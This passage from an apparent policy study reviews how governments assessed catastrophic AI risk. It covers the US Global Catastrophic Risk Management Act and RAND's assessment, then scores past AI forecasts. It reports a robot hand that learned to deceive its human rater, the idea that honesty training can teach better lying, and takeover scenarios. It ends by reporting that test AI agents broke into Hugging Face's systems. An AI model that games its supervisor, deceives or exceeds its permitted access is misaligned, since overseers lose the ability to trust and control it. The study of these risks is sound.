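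On 11 October, senators offered the text of the risk management bill as part of a long amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022). Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so members often attach smaller bills that might never get their own vote. President Biden signed that year's act on 23 December. ChatGPT had been released three weeks earlier, months after the senators made their case for the risk management bill.

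### What the bill lost on the way

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) is the bill as Portman and Peters introduced it. The final law is weaker in most respects.

| | Bill of June 2022 | Law of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with a new committee of senior officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
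| Assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Required | Not required |
| Report on whether the government could keep working, with a budget proposal | Required | Not required |
| Strategy for helping the public | Due within a year | No deadline |

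The shift of responsibility from the president to the Secretary of Homeland Security probably matters most. A president can order the Pentagon or the energy department to contribute, but the U.S. Code gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work. The UK's emergency planners had the same problem with other departments.

The original committee would also have included the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Intelligence Council. The law lists officials from sixteen parts of the government, including NASA and the Treasury, for the secretary to work with, but it omits both intelligence officials. The secretary may add others, but the law does not require the intelligence agencies to share what they know about AI projects abroad.

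### What the law covers

The law does not name AI. It gives six examples of threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

The words "accidental" and "development" matter because they cover a laboratory that loses control of its own system. GAO's 2018 survey of long-range threats had no obvious place for that. But a secretary could have complied with the Act by writing about engineered viruses and ignoring AI. The first assessment included AI because the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked for it.

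The law counts only extinction as an existential risk, but this makes little practical difference because the secretary must also assess global catastrophes. Its definition of a threat is broader and includes anything that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", which seems to cover a long national blackout that left other countries unharmed.

The secretary's report must include, among other things:

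- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences;
- similar estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how research or money could help;
- proposals for assessing the risks continuously.

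The exception for estimates that are not feasible applies to individual threats but not to the combined figure.

The law then requires the secretary to add an annex to each of the government's main disaster plans, with a strategy for providing food, water, shelter, health care and public safety after a catastrophe. Within a year of that, FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy, and within a year of the exercise, the secretary must report the results to Congress. The law sets no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines depend on it, so officials could put off all three steps indefinitely without missing a deadline.

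Planners writing the annex must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are at war or otherwise unavailable. These assumptions would be useful in planning for a disaster in which AI had disabled power and communications. But the strategy concerns relief after a catastrophe has begun, and the law gives nobody the job or the power to stop a dangerous AI system.

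### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) was the result. Two of the researchers covered AI and three covered supervolcanoes. Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the 2016 White House research plan and was by then at RAND, was one of their advisers.

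RAND announced the assessment in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October, ten months after the secretary's report was due. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) credits the department with publishing it, although RAND states that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's official views.

The researchers searched scientific databases for unclassified studies of each hazard. They then asked how the hazard could become a catastrophe and what direct harm it would do in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. The last category allowed the researchers to treat a disaster as a catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people.

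| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Expected change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3,000 metres wide about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of space | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
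| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear when and where | Constant |

Willis and colleagues did not build the assessment around probabilities because there was so little evidence for some hazards that they would have had low confidence in any figure, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also said the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

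The figures for volcanoes and AI illustrate the second reason. A rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years gives about a 1 in 500 chance of one during the law's 30-year period. The assessment's AI chapter reports a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them AI experts, put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 5 percent. By these figures, an AI catastrophe is about 25 times as likely as a supereruption. But nobody can check the AI figure against a record like the old ash deposits that geologists can use to check the volcano figure.

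Still, Congress had asked for expert estimates, and even poor estimates are worth having if readers know how poor they are. The researchers did not include a combined 30-year figure in their list of tasks, although the law requires one. Their summary is also inconsistent, since it gives a range of estimates for nuclear war, though one almost too wide to be useful, and no range for AI. A member of Congress would have to read the AI chapter to learn about the 5 percent figure, or about a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

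### What RAND said about AI

According to Willis and colleagues, AI differs from the other hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compared it to pouring petrol on a fire, because it makes other dangers worse. A terrorist could use it to design a new disease, or a government could rely on it too heavily in a nuclear crisis. AI could also reduce some of these risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

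Willis and colleagues explain clearly, with good examples, how AI can go wrong without any malice. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and had a person reward it whenever it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This system actually learned to fool its supervisor, unlike the cleaning robot that hid the mess, which was a 2016 thought experiment. Willis and colleagues added that training an AI to be honest could backfire, since a trainer can punish only the lies it detects and may end up teaching the system to lie better.

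They were much more dismissive of the risk that a very capable AI would take control from people. They called its likelihood over a century "unknowable" but found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years.

The 30-year claim is poorly supported. The researchers had already said there was little evidence of any kind about catastrophic risk from AI, so the lack of evidence here is not very reassuring. They cite two works for the claim, one about whether AI could be conscious and one arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities may result from how researchers measure them. An AI does not need to be conscious to pursue the wrong goal, and steady progress could also produce a dangerous system within 30 years.

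Willis and colleagues raised a better objection when they asked what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. They wrote that such scenarios were still "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles", which fairly described the paperclip story and much of the literature that followed it. But their task included identifying catastrophic scenarios, even very unlikely ones, so they could have tried to write a better one.

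On loss of control, the assessment therefore reaches the third of the six steps, where people argue about a danger. It gets closer to the fourth on AI that makes existing threats worse. In one example, attackers send fake discount offers that persuade households to use electricity at peak times, causing widespread power cuts that affect hospitals. The law was already on the sixth step because it required officials to act. Congress created this duty before anyone had produced the scenario or estimate that officials needed to carry it out.

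### From the assessment to a plan

The researchers suggested several ways to prevent a catastrophe from AI, including safer design, human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring of systems in use, and the ability to withdraw faulty ones. They also listed a pause in AI development until safety measures were ready. The act did not give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order AI companies to take any of these steps.

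For response and recovery, they wrote that planning was "not applicable" to AI, because there were too many undefined ways in which a catastrophe could happen. This is awkward, because response and recovery are what the law's annex is for. They also recommended that governments develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence behind it, which would let officials leave AI until last. (Another of their recommendations was to adapt planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, so they did not mean that officials should ignore it.)

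"Not applicable" is too strong, because the general resilience that the House of Lords committee wanted would also help in a blackout caused by AI.

The act provides no funding, which could be another obstacle. When the Congressional Budget Office reviewed the committee's version, it did not estimate what agencies would have to spend to carry it out. It is unclear whether the department has since written the annexes or FEMA has held the exercise.

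The duties were still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Report Required* and *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, and they still belonged to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The next assessment is due in December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, but AI can change a great deal in that time. If officials had delivered an assessment in December 2012, the year deep learning won the ImageNet contest, they would not have owed Congress another until December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release.

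## How far the scenarios went, and why few changed policy

Before 2023, none of the ten cases included a published official account of how people might lose control of very capable AI that gave a sequence of events, a timescale and an estimate of the damage. The table shows the highest step each case had reached by the end of 2022. The steps are absent (1), mentioned (2), argued about (3), developed into a scenario (4), given a likelihood or impact (5), and turned into a duty, plan or budget (6).

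| Case | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 White House reports | 3 | Officials explained the fear and why they doubted it, but only outlined how it might come true. |
| Intelligence and defence trend reports | 3 | JASON gave reasons not to worry; the National Intelligence Council only named "runaway AI". |
| GAO and the Congressional Research Service | 2 | GAO published general AI as an example of a threat without explaining the danger. |
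| European Parliament study | 3 | Outside experts argued both sides, and the Parliament did not choose between them. |
| EU foresight bodies | 2 | The Commission's think tank repeated Hawking's warning about human survival but applied it to misuse. |
| United Nations | 3 | Bostrom explained the control problem to diplomats in 2015, but UN officials did not take it up. |
| UK risk registers | 1 | The only sentence on AI, in 2020, was about work and the economy. |
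| House of Lords inquiry | 2 | One witness mentioned the dispute over existential risk from AI but gave neither side's reasons. |
| Researchers and the UK government | 6, weakly | The government asked the Office for AI to coordinate work on long-term risks. |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 6 | Congress ordered an assessment of threats from emerging technologies, though the law does not name AI. |

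Congress and the UK government, the two cases on the sixth step, skipped the fourth. They gave officials a duty to assess long-term dangers before anyone had described to those officials what a catastrophe from AI would look like. Ord had estimated how likely such a catastrophe was, but the UK government did not adopt his estimate.

The White House came closest to an official scenario, but planners could not have rehearsed its outline because it did not specify what would fail first or how long events would take. Häggström's paperclip story has the same gaps. Yet some of the bodies that neglected AI described other disasters in detail. The National Intelligence Council gave dates and places for its famine, ESPAS counted the fragments in its orbital collision, and the House of Lords committee worked out how many hours' warning Britain would have of a solar storm.

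### Time windows and likelihood figures

Short time windows help explain the UK registers' treatment of advanced AI. Officials looked five years ahead, and later only two, while researchers in surveys typically gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 or some later date. But short windows cannot explain Global Trends 2040, GAO's survey of long-range threats or Our Common Agenda, all of which looked much further ahead and still gave catastrophic AI a phrase at most.

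A longer window would not have been enough if officials rarely updated their assessments. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute told the House of Lords committee that officials should also consider the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Other witnesses wanted a register that officials updated continually. Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientist, agreed that officials should keep watching risks but thought they also needed a regular deadline to force them to act.

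The demand for a likelihood figure is also a plausible explanation for the registers, which had a minimum likelihood for accidents and natural hazards. It does not work for the White House, the National Intelligence Council, the European Parliament or the UN, none of which needed a number before writing about a danger. Even the registers were flexible enough to include attacks, although the House of Lords committee noted that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks.

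Officials could also have used a method that let them list AI as a risk without inventing a probability. The House of Lords report describes a system by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which uses nine indicators, including uncertainty, reversibility and the delay between a cause and its harm. Renn sorts risks into six classes named after Greek myths. The "Pandora's box" class covers risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. His example is organic pollutants, but the description also fits advanced AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the system. A minister could not have used it to decide how much to spend on AI.

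### Formats and owners

UK officials designed their risk register for discrete events. They classed AI as a long-term trend and did not score such trends. ESPAS and the National Intelligence Council started from trends already under way, which left little room for AGI, an event that might or might not happen. Format helps explain what all three wrote about AI, but not what was in the White House report, the European Parliament's essays or GAO's technology assessment, which were about AI and could have covered any aspect of it. The House of Lords committee criticised the focus on discrete events but still wrote little about AI.

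The lack of a responsible department fits the UK registers too, and there is evidence of the same problem in Germany. *Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions* (Priebe, Veit and Warnke, 2024) draws on interviews with 31 federal civil servants, including at least one from every ministry. All of them saw the ministries' independence as the main barrier to planning ahead. They said they had nowhere to discuss new phenomena that did not yet have an "owner". One compared policy areas to garden allotments whose tenants resent intruders, which made foresight a "king without a kingdom". Most of the interviewees had commissioned or managed foresight work, so they may have been inclined to think colleagues undervalued it.

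Some bodies were responsible for AI and still did not write a scenario. The White House had a subcommittee on AI, the Joint Research Centre ran AI Watch, and UNICRI had an AI centre in The Hague. Each had other work to do on existing AI. A government can act on a danger more easily when a specific body is responsible for it, but that body still has to regard the danger as part of its job.

### What authors could say and what they believed

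The National Intelligence Council, GAO's technology assessors, the Congressional Research Service and ESPAS could not recommend particular policies. The European Parliament's essayists and Bostrom at the UN spoke only for themselves. These limits help explain why their work led to little policy. They do not explain why it contained no usable scenario for advanced AI, since the National Intelligence Council wrote a famine scenario under the same rule.

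Those who were free to recommend policy did only a little better. The White House asked for research and monitoring, while the European Commission's think tank, Guterres and the House of Lords committee proposed nothing specifically for loss of control. A lack of authority mattered less when someone in power wanted to use the work. Ord and his colleagues spoke only for themselves, but the UK's AI strategy contained proposals similar to theirs. The Senate committee cited the National Intelligence Council's passage on runaway AI in support of the 2022 Act.

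The belief that AGI was decades away best explains the American reports of 2016 to 2018. The White House, GAO and the Congressional Research Service all reported some version of it, and JASON thought AGI was not close. The White House also argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about AGI were justified. The belief does not explain *Global Trends 2040*, which called the emergence of AGI unclear. Häggström and *Future Proof* accepted that AGI might be decades away and still called for governments to start work.

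Reports also described climate change in detail, even though the dates were distant. The House of Lords report includes an extreme case in which seas rise by two metres by 2100 and five metres by 2150. Climate scientists had already worked out such scenarios, as space scientists had for solar storms. No comparable group had produced an AI scenario that planners could use. That absence fits all ten cases better than any of the other causes, but it is only a partial explanation because officials could have asked for a scenario. The UK had an expert group on space weather within months of noticing the gap.

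### Elections and budgets

Politicians have little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster. Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, told the House of Lords committee that "not in my term of office" thinking might prevent democracies from taking a long view. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, added that the public may see preparation as a waste if the disaster does not happen. Even Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, 1 in 10 over a century, is only about 1 in 200 over a five-year parliament if spread evenly. A minister who accepted his figure and paid for precautions would almost certainly leave office before they had any visible benefit.

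This explanation fits the UK government's refusal to create an independent risk office, and an American law that assigned duties but provided no funding. It fits the reports less well, because the analysts at GAO and the National Intelligence Council did not have to face voters and could easily have added a page on loss of control.

Priebe and colleagues found that German civil servants were reluctant to publish unpleasant scenarios because politicians and journalists often mistake them for predictions or even plans. This concern may also have made some officials wary of publishing a story about AI escaping control, although the National Intelligence Council did publish one about a global famine and deadly riots in Philadelphia.

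### Influenza had everything AI lacked

Pandemic influenza is a useful comparison because it had few of AI's disadvantages. Officials considered it likely within a few years, had estimates of how many people it could kill, and could describe it as a single event. The health department was responsible for it, and nobody thought it was science fiction. The House of Lords committee reported in 2021 that pandemics had been in the top tier of UK security risks for a decade. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world for health security capabilities.

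The government also rehearsed for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise in October 2016 with more than 950 participants, including officials from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency planners and six prisons. They imagined the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and social care could not expand enough to cope. They concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

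Hallett then traces what happened to the lessons:

- **February 2017:** Theresa May, the prime minister, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the country's greatest risk. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion.
- **March 2017:** Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which aimed to finish its work by early 2018. Its work plan left out three issues from the February meeting, including more radical ways to stop the disease spreading.
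- **August 2017:** The head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat warned that the programme still lacked resources.
- **April 2018:** Two ministers reported that "a lot has been achieved", but set out another year of work.
- **November 2018 to November 2019:** The board did not meet.
- **23 January 2020:** The board met again, after COVID-19 had already begun to spread in China.

The committee of ministers never met after February 2017. Karen Reddin, who took part in the exercise, told the House of Lords committee that the EU referendum and Brexit had left a "lack of will" to carry out the exercise's lessons. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told Hallett that the board's existence had reassured him. He thought it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". He might have asked more questions without it.

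Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal for a MERS outbreak, identified 12 actions to take. According to Hallett, the health department never assigned them to anyone. Officials partly carried out some of them, but did not finish a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS or a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation.

The comparison with AI has limits. COVID-19 was not influenza, and Hallett criticises Cygnus for not testing whether officials could stop transmission early. Carrying out all 22 lessons would therefore have left gaps, although extra hospital capacity would have helped with either disease. The register was still useful, because its attention to influenza led to an exercise that exposed real weaknesses.

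Still, influenza shows that listing a risk in the register does not ensure that anyone prepares for it. Of the causes considered above, only the pressure of elections, budgets and competing work applies strongly to both influenza and AI. The other causes help explain why officials left AI out, but even without those causes, they might not have prepared for it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry addressed the lack of follow-up by recommending a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness, similar to the office the House of Lords committee had proposed. The UK government reported its progress in June 2025, including on publishing the lessons of exercises. An exercise on losing control of an AI system would need the same arrangements, with a named person responsible for each lesson and someone outside the department checking the results.

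### How foresight gets lost before a decision

Researchers find similar gaps between foresight and policy on other subjects. In Germany, 35 federal civil servants worked mainly on foresight, and ministries spent more than €10 million a year on it. Priebe and colleagues found that the results often remained "loose ends" because ministries had no formal rules, social pressure or shared understanding to make them use the work. The European Parliament's essays on AI had the same problem. Members cited the collection in 2020, but nobody was required to respond to Häggström's or Bentley's arguments.

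Foresight can also feature in a decision without changing anyone's mind. Priebe and colleagues point out that politicians use advice both to learn and to win support for what they already want, so they may select only the parts of a study that suit them. The Senate committee may have used Global Trends 2040 this way, since the bill's sponsors based their case mainly on COVID-19.

Recent work suggests this is a common problem. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) concluded that foresight too often remains separate from the planning that drives government decisions. Its report, *Embedding strategic foresight into strategic planning and management*, makes 27 recommendations for connecting the two. The World Economic Forum (2025) judged that most governments use foresight only sporadically and named Finland as a frequently cited exception.

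Finland requires ministers to take part in regular reports on the future, but this approach might not work everywhere. Most of the German civil servants doubted that compulsory foresight would help them and feared it would become a "paper tiger", another form to complete. They saw more promise in a unit working across departments, if it had high-level support and a clear mandate. Priebe and colleagues also suggest that parliaments, courts and the press could make foresight harder to ignore. Under the US Act, Congress can apply this kind of pressure by demanding the report it ordered.

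None of this proves that a better-placed foresight unit would have changed AI policy. A 2021 review published by the Government Office for Science found limited evidence on the impact of foresight, most of it about particular projects or units. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, notes that the field has no agreed benchmarks of quality. The OECD's *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* (2023) proposes ways to close what it calls the "strategic foresight impact gap" between expertise and its use, but presents them as hypotheses to test.

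### Was it reasonable to leave AI out?

An official in 2021 could have given good reasons for leaving advanced AI off the national risk register. Leading researchers disagreed about whether AI could threaten humanity, the best-known estimate of the probability was one philosopher's judgement, and officials had no past cases to study. They also had limited attention, and every new risk made the register harder to use. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the 2020 edition, with its 38 risks, was not much of a guide to where money should go. Letwin doubted that a comprehensive list was worth attempting, because the government could never anticipate everything. If some experts' fears had been enough to add AI, officials might have had to add nanotechnology weapons too.

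Disagreement among experts is a strong argument against expensive or hard-to-reverse commitments, such as halting AI research. It is a much weaker argument against monitoring, because it is also a reason to keep watching. Ord's proposed team of six specialists would have cost about £600,000 a year, a small fraction of what German ministries already spent on foresight. The specialists could have recorded what each side expected to see next and told ministers when the evidence changed, without having to decide who was right.

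Governments could also make contingency plans without settling the dispute. Letwin wanted the government to have "flexible responses that do not depend on having guessed what will happen". The House of Lords report describes an existing tool for this, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. These combine the consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power, with their greatest plausible scale and duration, so that one plan can serve several emergencies.

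Planners could have tested such a plan against a blackout caused by an AI system, for example by asking how engineers would communicate if they could not trust their computers. The answer would also have helped in an ordinary cyberattack.

One argument for the omission is that even cheap work takes officials' time, and that Cygnus shows how easily they abandon it when something more urgent comes up. That is a real risk for a board of officials with other jobs, but a smaller one for specialists whose only job is to follow AI, provided that someone senior has to read what they write.

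## How the forecasts compare with what happened

The official reports overestimated some advances in AI and underestimated others. Officials and their advisers expected humanlike robots to work on their own sooner than the robots did, and some doubted that one kind of software could learn many kinds of task, which it soon did. Their most important forecast, that AI as capable as people was at least decades away, has not been proved right or wrong after ten years.

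### Scoring the claims

A claim counts as a forecast here only if events could prove it wrong and it has either a date or a clear direction. Two statements fail this test, though both were reasonable. Häggström thought superintelligence might arrive within decades, within centuries, or never, which fits any outcome. The National Intelligence Council said in 2021 that the emergence of AGI was unclear, which events could not prove wrong either.

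Scenarios are more fairly judged by whether the set covered what happened, because their writers do not claim that any one of them will come true. ESPAS wrote that foresight is "never about one future, but about different possible futures". The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) separated megatrends, which the council thought likely, from "game-changers" that could go either way. The council's five scenarios for 2040 cover the rivalry between the United States and China well, but none includes software that can do a wide range of mental work, which companies were selling about two years after the scenarios were published.

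The ten claims in this table are not a random sample, so the verdicts do not measure how good any organisation is at forecasting.

| Claim | Source | Due | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles will operate on their own | ESPAS, 2015 | About 2025 | Driverless taxis work in some US and Chinese cities | Partly right |
| Humanlike robots will operate on their own | ESPAS, 2015 | About 2025 | Most work in entertainment, research or data collection | Expected too soon |
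| General AI is at least decades away | White House, October 2016 | 2036 or later | Experts disagree | Open |
| Machines will match or beat people at more and more tasks | White House, December 2016 | 2036 | Large gains in mathematics and computer use | Right so far |
| With enough data, deep learning might discuss what people in a picture will do next | JASON, 2017 | No date | Ordinary chatbots can do this | Right |
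| Abstract reasoning will need a new kind of system | GAO, 2018, using DARPA's scheme | No date | Systems that learn from data solve Olympiad problems | Mostly wrong |
| General AI is "many decades" away | Congressional Research Service, 2018 | About 2050 | Experts disagree | Open |
| Each kind of problem needs its own structure | Bentley, 2018 | No date | One type of network handles many kinds | Mostly wrong |
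| AI could double growth in 12 economies | Consultants cited by GAO, 2018 | 2035 | Too early to judge | Open |
| Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI | ESPAS, 2019 | No date | American and Chinese companies make the top models | Right |

Some forecasts were correct but of little use. The White House prediction of December 2016 was almost bound to come true because it did not specify which tasks machines would master. The foreword to ESPAS's *Challenges and Choices for Europe Global Trends to 2030* (2019) presented Europe's lag as a fact rather than a forecast, but the lag lasted. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) includes a ranking based on people's votes between models, and in March 2026 all six companies in the top tier were American or Chinese.

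DARPA's scheme, which GAO borrowed, rated systems that learn patterns from data as having little ability to reason. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think, a descendant of those systems, scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Developers had added training in step-by-step reasoning to the existing kind of network, which weakens a possible defense of the scheme, that this training was the start of DARPA's third wave.

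### Cars and humanlike robots

ESPAS gave a good date for self-driving vehicles. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities in 2025, and that Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in China. Most of these services operate in places with good weather, and remote operators can take over when necessary. ESPAS did not say how widely self-driving vehicles would be used, so a transport ministry could not have planned much around its forecast.

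Humanlike robots are further behind. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, customers wanted over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 for entertainment, research or gathering data. Some have done useful factory work. In a ten-month trial at a BMW plant, a robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW added safety barriers and improved its wireless coverage for the trial.

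Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls one cause the "blind gymnast" problem. Engineers train robots in computer simulations because a simulated robot can practise a movement many times in seconds. The real robot then performs its routine impressively, but falters when it meets a kerb or a small child that was not in the simulation. Companies that build chatbots could start with text people had already written, but robot makers had no comparable record of how people handle objects. Some now pay people to wear sensors while they work.

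### The milestones of 2016

In a report excerpted by MIRI, White House officials listed three signs that General AI might be approaching. Researchers have achieved two of them, but not the third, a household robot.

One sign was a single method that could handle problems that had previously required several. Developers now start most leading systems the same way, by training a large network on a huge amount of data and then refining it with feedback. Stanford HAI reports that the resulting models score between 60 and 90 percent on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. On a test of using ordinary computer programs, the best score rose from about 12 to 66 percent, within six points of human performance. Astra, OpenAI's latest language model, was not designed for the physical world, but when connected to a robot arm it can teach itself to paint a picture of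 the Golden Gate Bridge.

This method still produces uneven results. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Robots and driverless cars still rely on specialist models, so Bentley's list of things that no single method could do is still partly accurate. But the milestone required only a larger range of problems, and the range is now very large.

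AI systems can now also transfer what they learn from one task to another. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested this by leaving out parts of a robot's training data. With all the data, the robot followed 94 percent of instructions in tests unlike its training. It followed 80 percent without pictures and captions from the web, and 33 percent without data from stationary robots in other homes. The robot was therefore using what it had learned from captions and from robots with different bodies.

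ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, is meant to answer the objection that large models have already seen something like almost every task. Players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels when it could use OpenAI's own memory tools.

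The remaining milestone was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. The best recent evidence comes from Figure, a Californian company that tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed 56 percent of their trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists only three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. Nobody outside the company has checked the results.

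A household robot needs a success rate much higher than 56 percent. If a day's cleaning consisted of ten chores and a robot had a 56 percent chance of completing each one independently, it would finish all ten on about one day in 330. To finish them all on nine days out of ten, it would need to succeed at each chore about 99 percent of the time.

Stanford HAI reports a much lower success rate for household tasks, 12 percent. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces that rate to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark based on 1,000 household activities. The benchmark runs in a simulator, so it does not measure how robots perform in people's homes, although Stanford HAI calls the tasks "real". It covers many more activities than Figure's trials.

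1X takes orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO and offers remote human help with anything the robot can't yet do. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout.

The researchers the White House consulted had disagreed about which path would lead to General AI. An official who watched only for a capable cleaning robot, a milestone on one of those paths, would not have seen the arrival of ChatGPT as a warning.

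### General AI after ten years

In 2016 the White House forecast that general AI was "at least decades" away. That means at least two decades, so nobody can confirm the forecast before 2036, although events could disprove it sooner. The reasoning behind it has held up poorly. Officials saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, but OpenAI then closed much of that gap by making a text-predicting network larger.

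METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, offers one measure of how fast the gap is closing. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected some recent values down by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

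If the length of task that a model can complete half the time doubled every four months, a model that can now handle 16-hour tasks would handle tasks that take a person a working month in a little over a year. This is a weak basis for predicting General AI. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it does not have enough longer tasks. Most of its tasks are in software and have results that a computer can check, unlike much of what managers, nurses or diplomats do. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from a worker.

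ARC Prize's results in September 2026 are also hard to interpret. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models. The best score with that setup was about 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March, so even the lower result is a large improvement.

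ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. But ARC Prize had also wrongly forecast that AI would keep needing more actions than people do to learn a game, even after it could win.

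Surveys of experts mostly support the White House's date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrived before 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

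There is some reason to doubt these dates. The AI Impacts survey is older than most of the evidence above, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress. A UK minister told Parliament in January 2026 that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030. If it does, the White House forecast will have been at least six years too late.

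Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, since a model could come close to meeting one while remaining far from another. A model that cannot reliably read a clock falls short of what the White House meant by General AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used the standard of outperforming nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. ARC Prize asks whether a system can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

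President Obama hoped that people would see General AI coming, but that also depends on good measurements. Stanford HAI found that AI now masters some tests within months, though their designers expected them to last for years. It also cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, with up to 42 percent of the questions invalid in one case. Officials can therefore see that AI is improving quickly, but will have more trouble telling how far it is from General AI.

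### When AI agents broke into Hugging Face

The official reports expressed fears about machines that people could not control, as well as about capable machines in general. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

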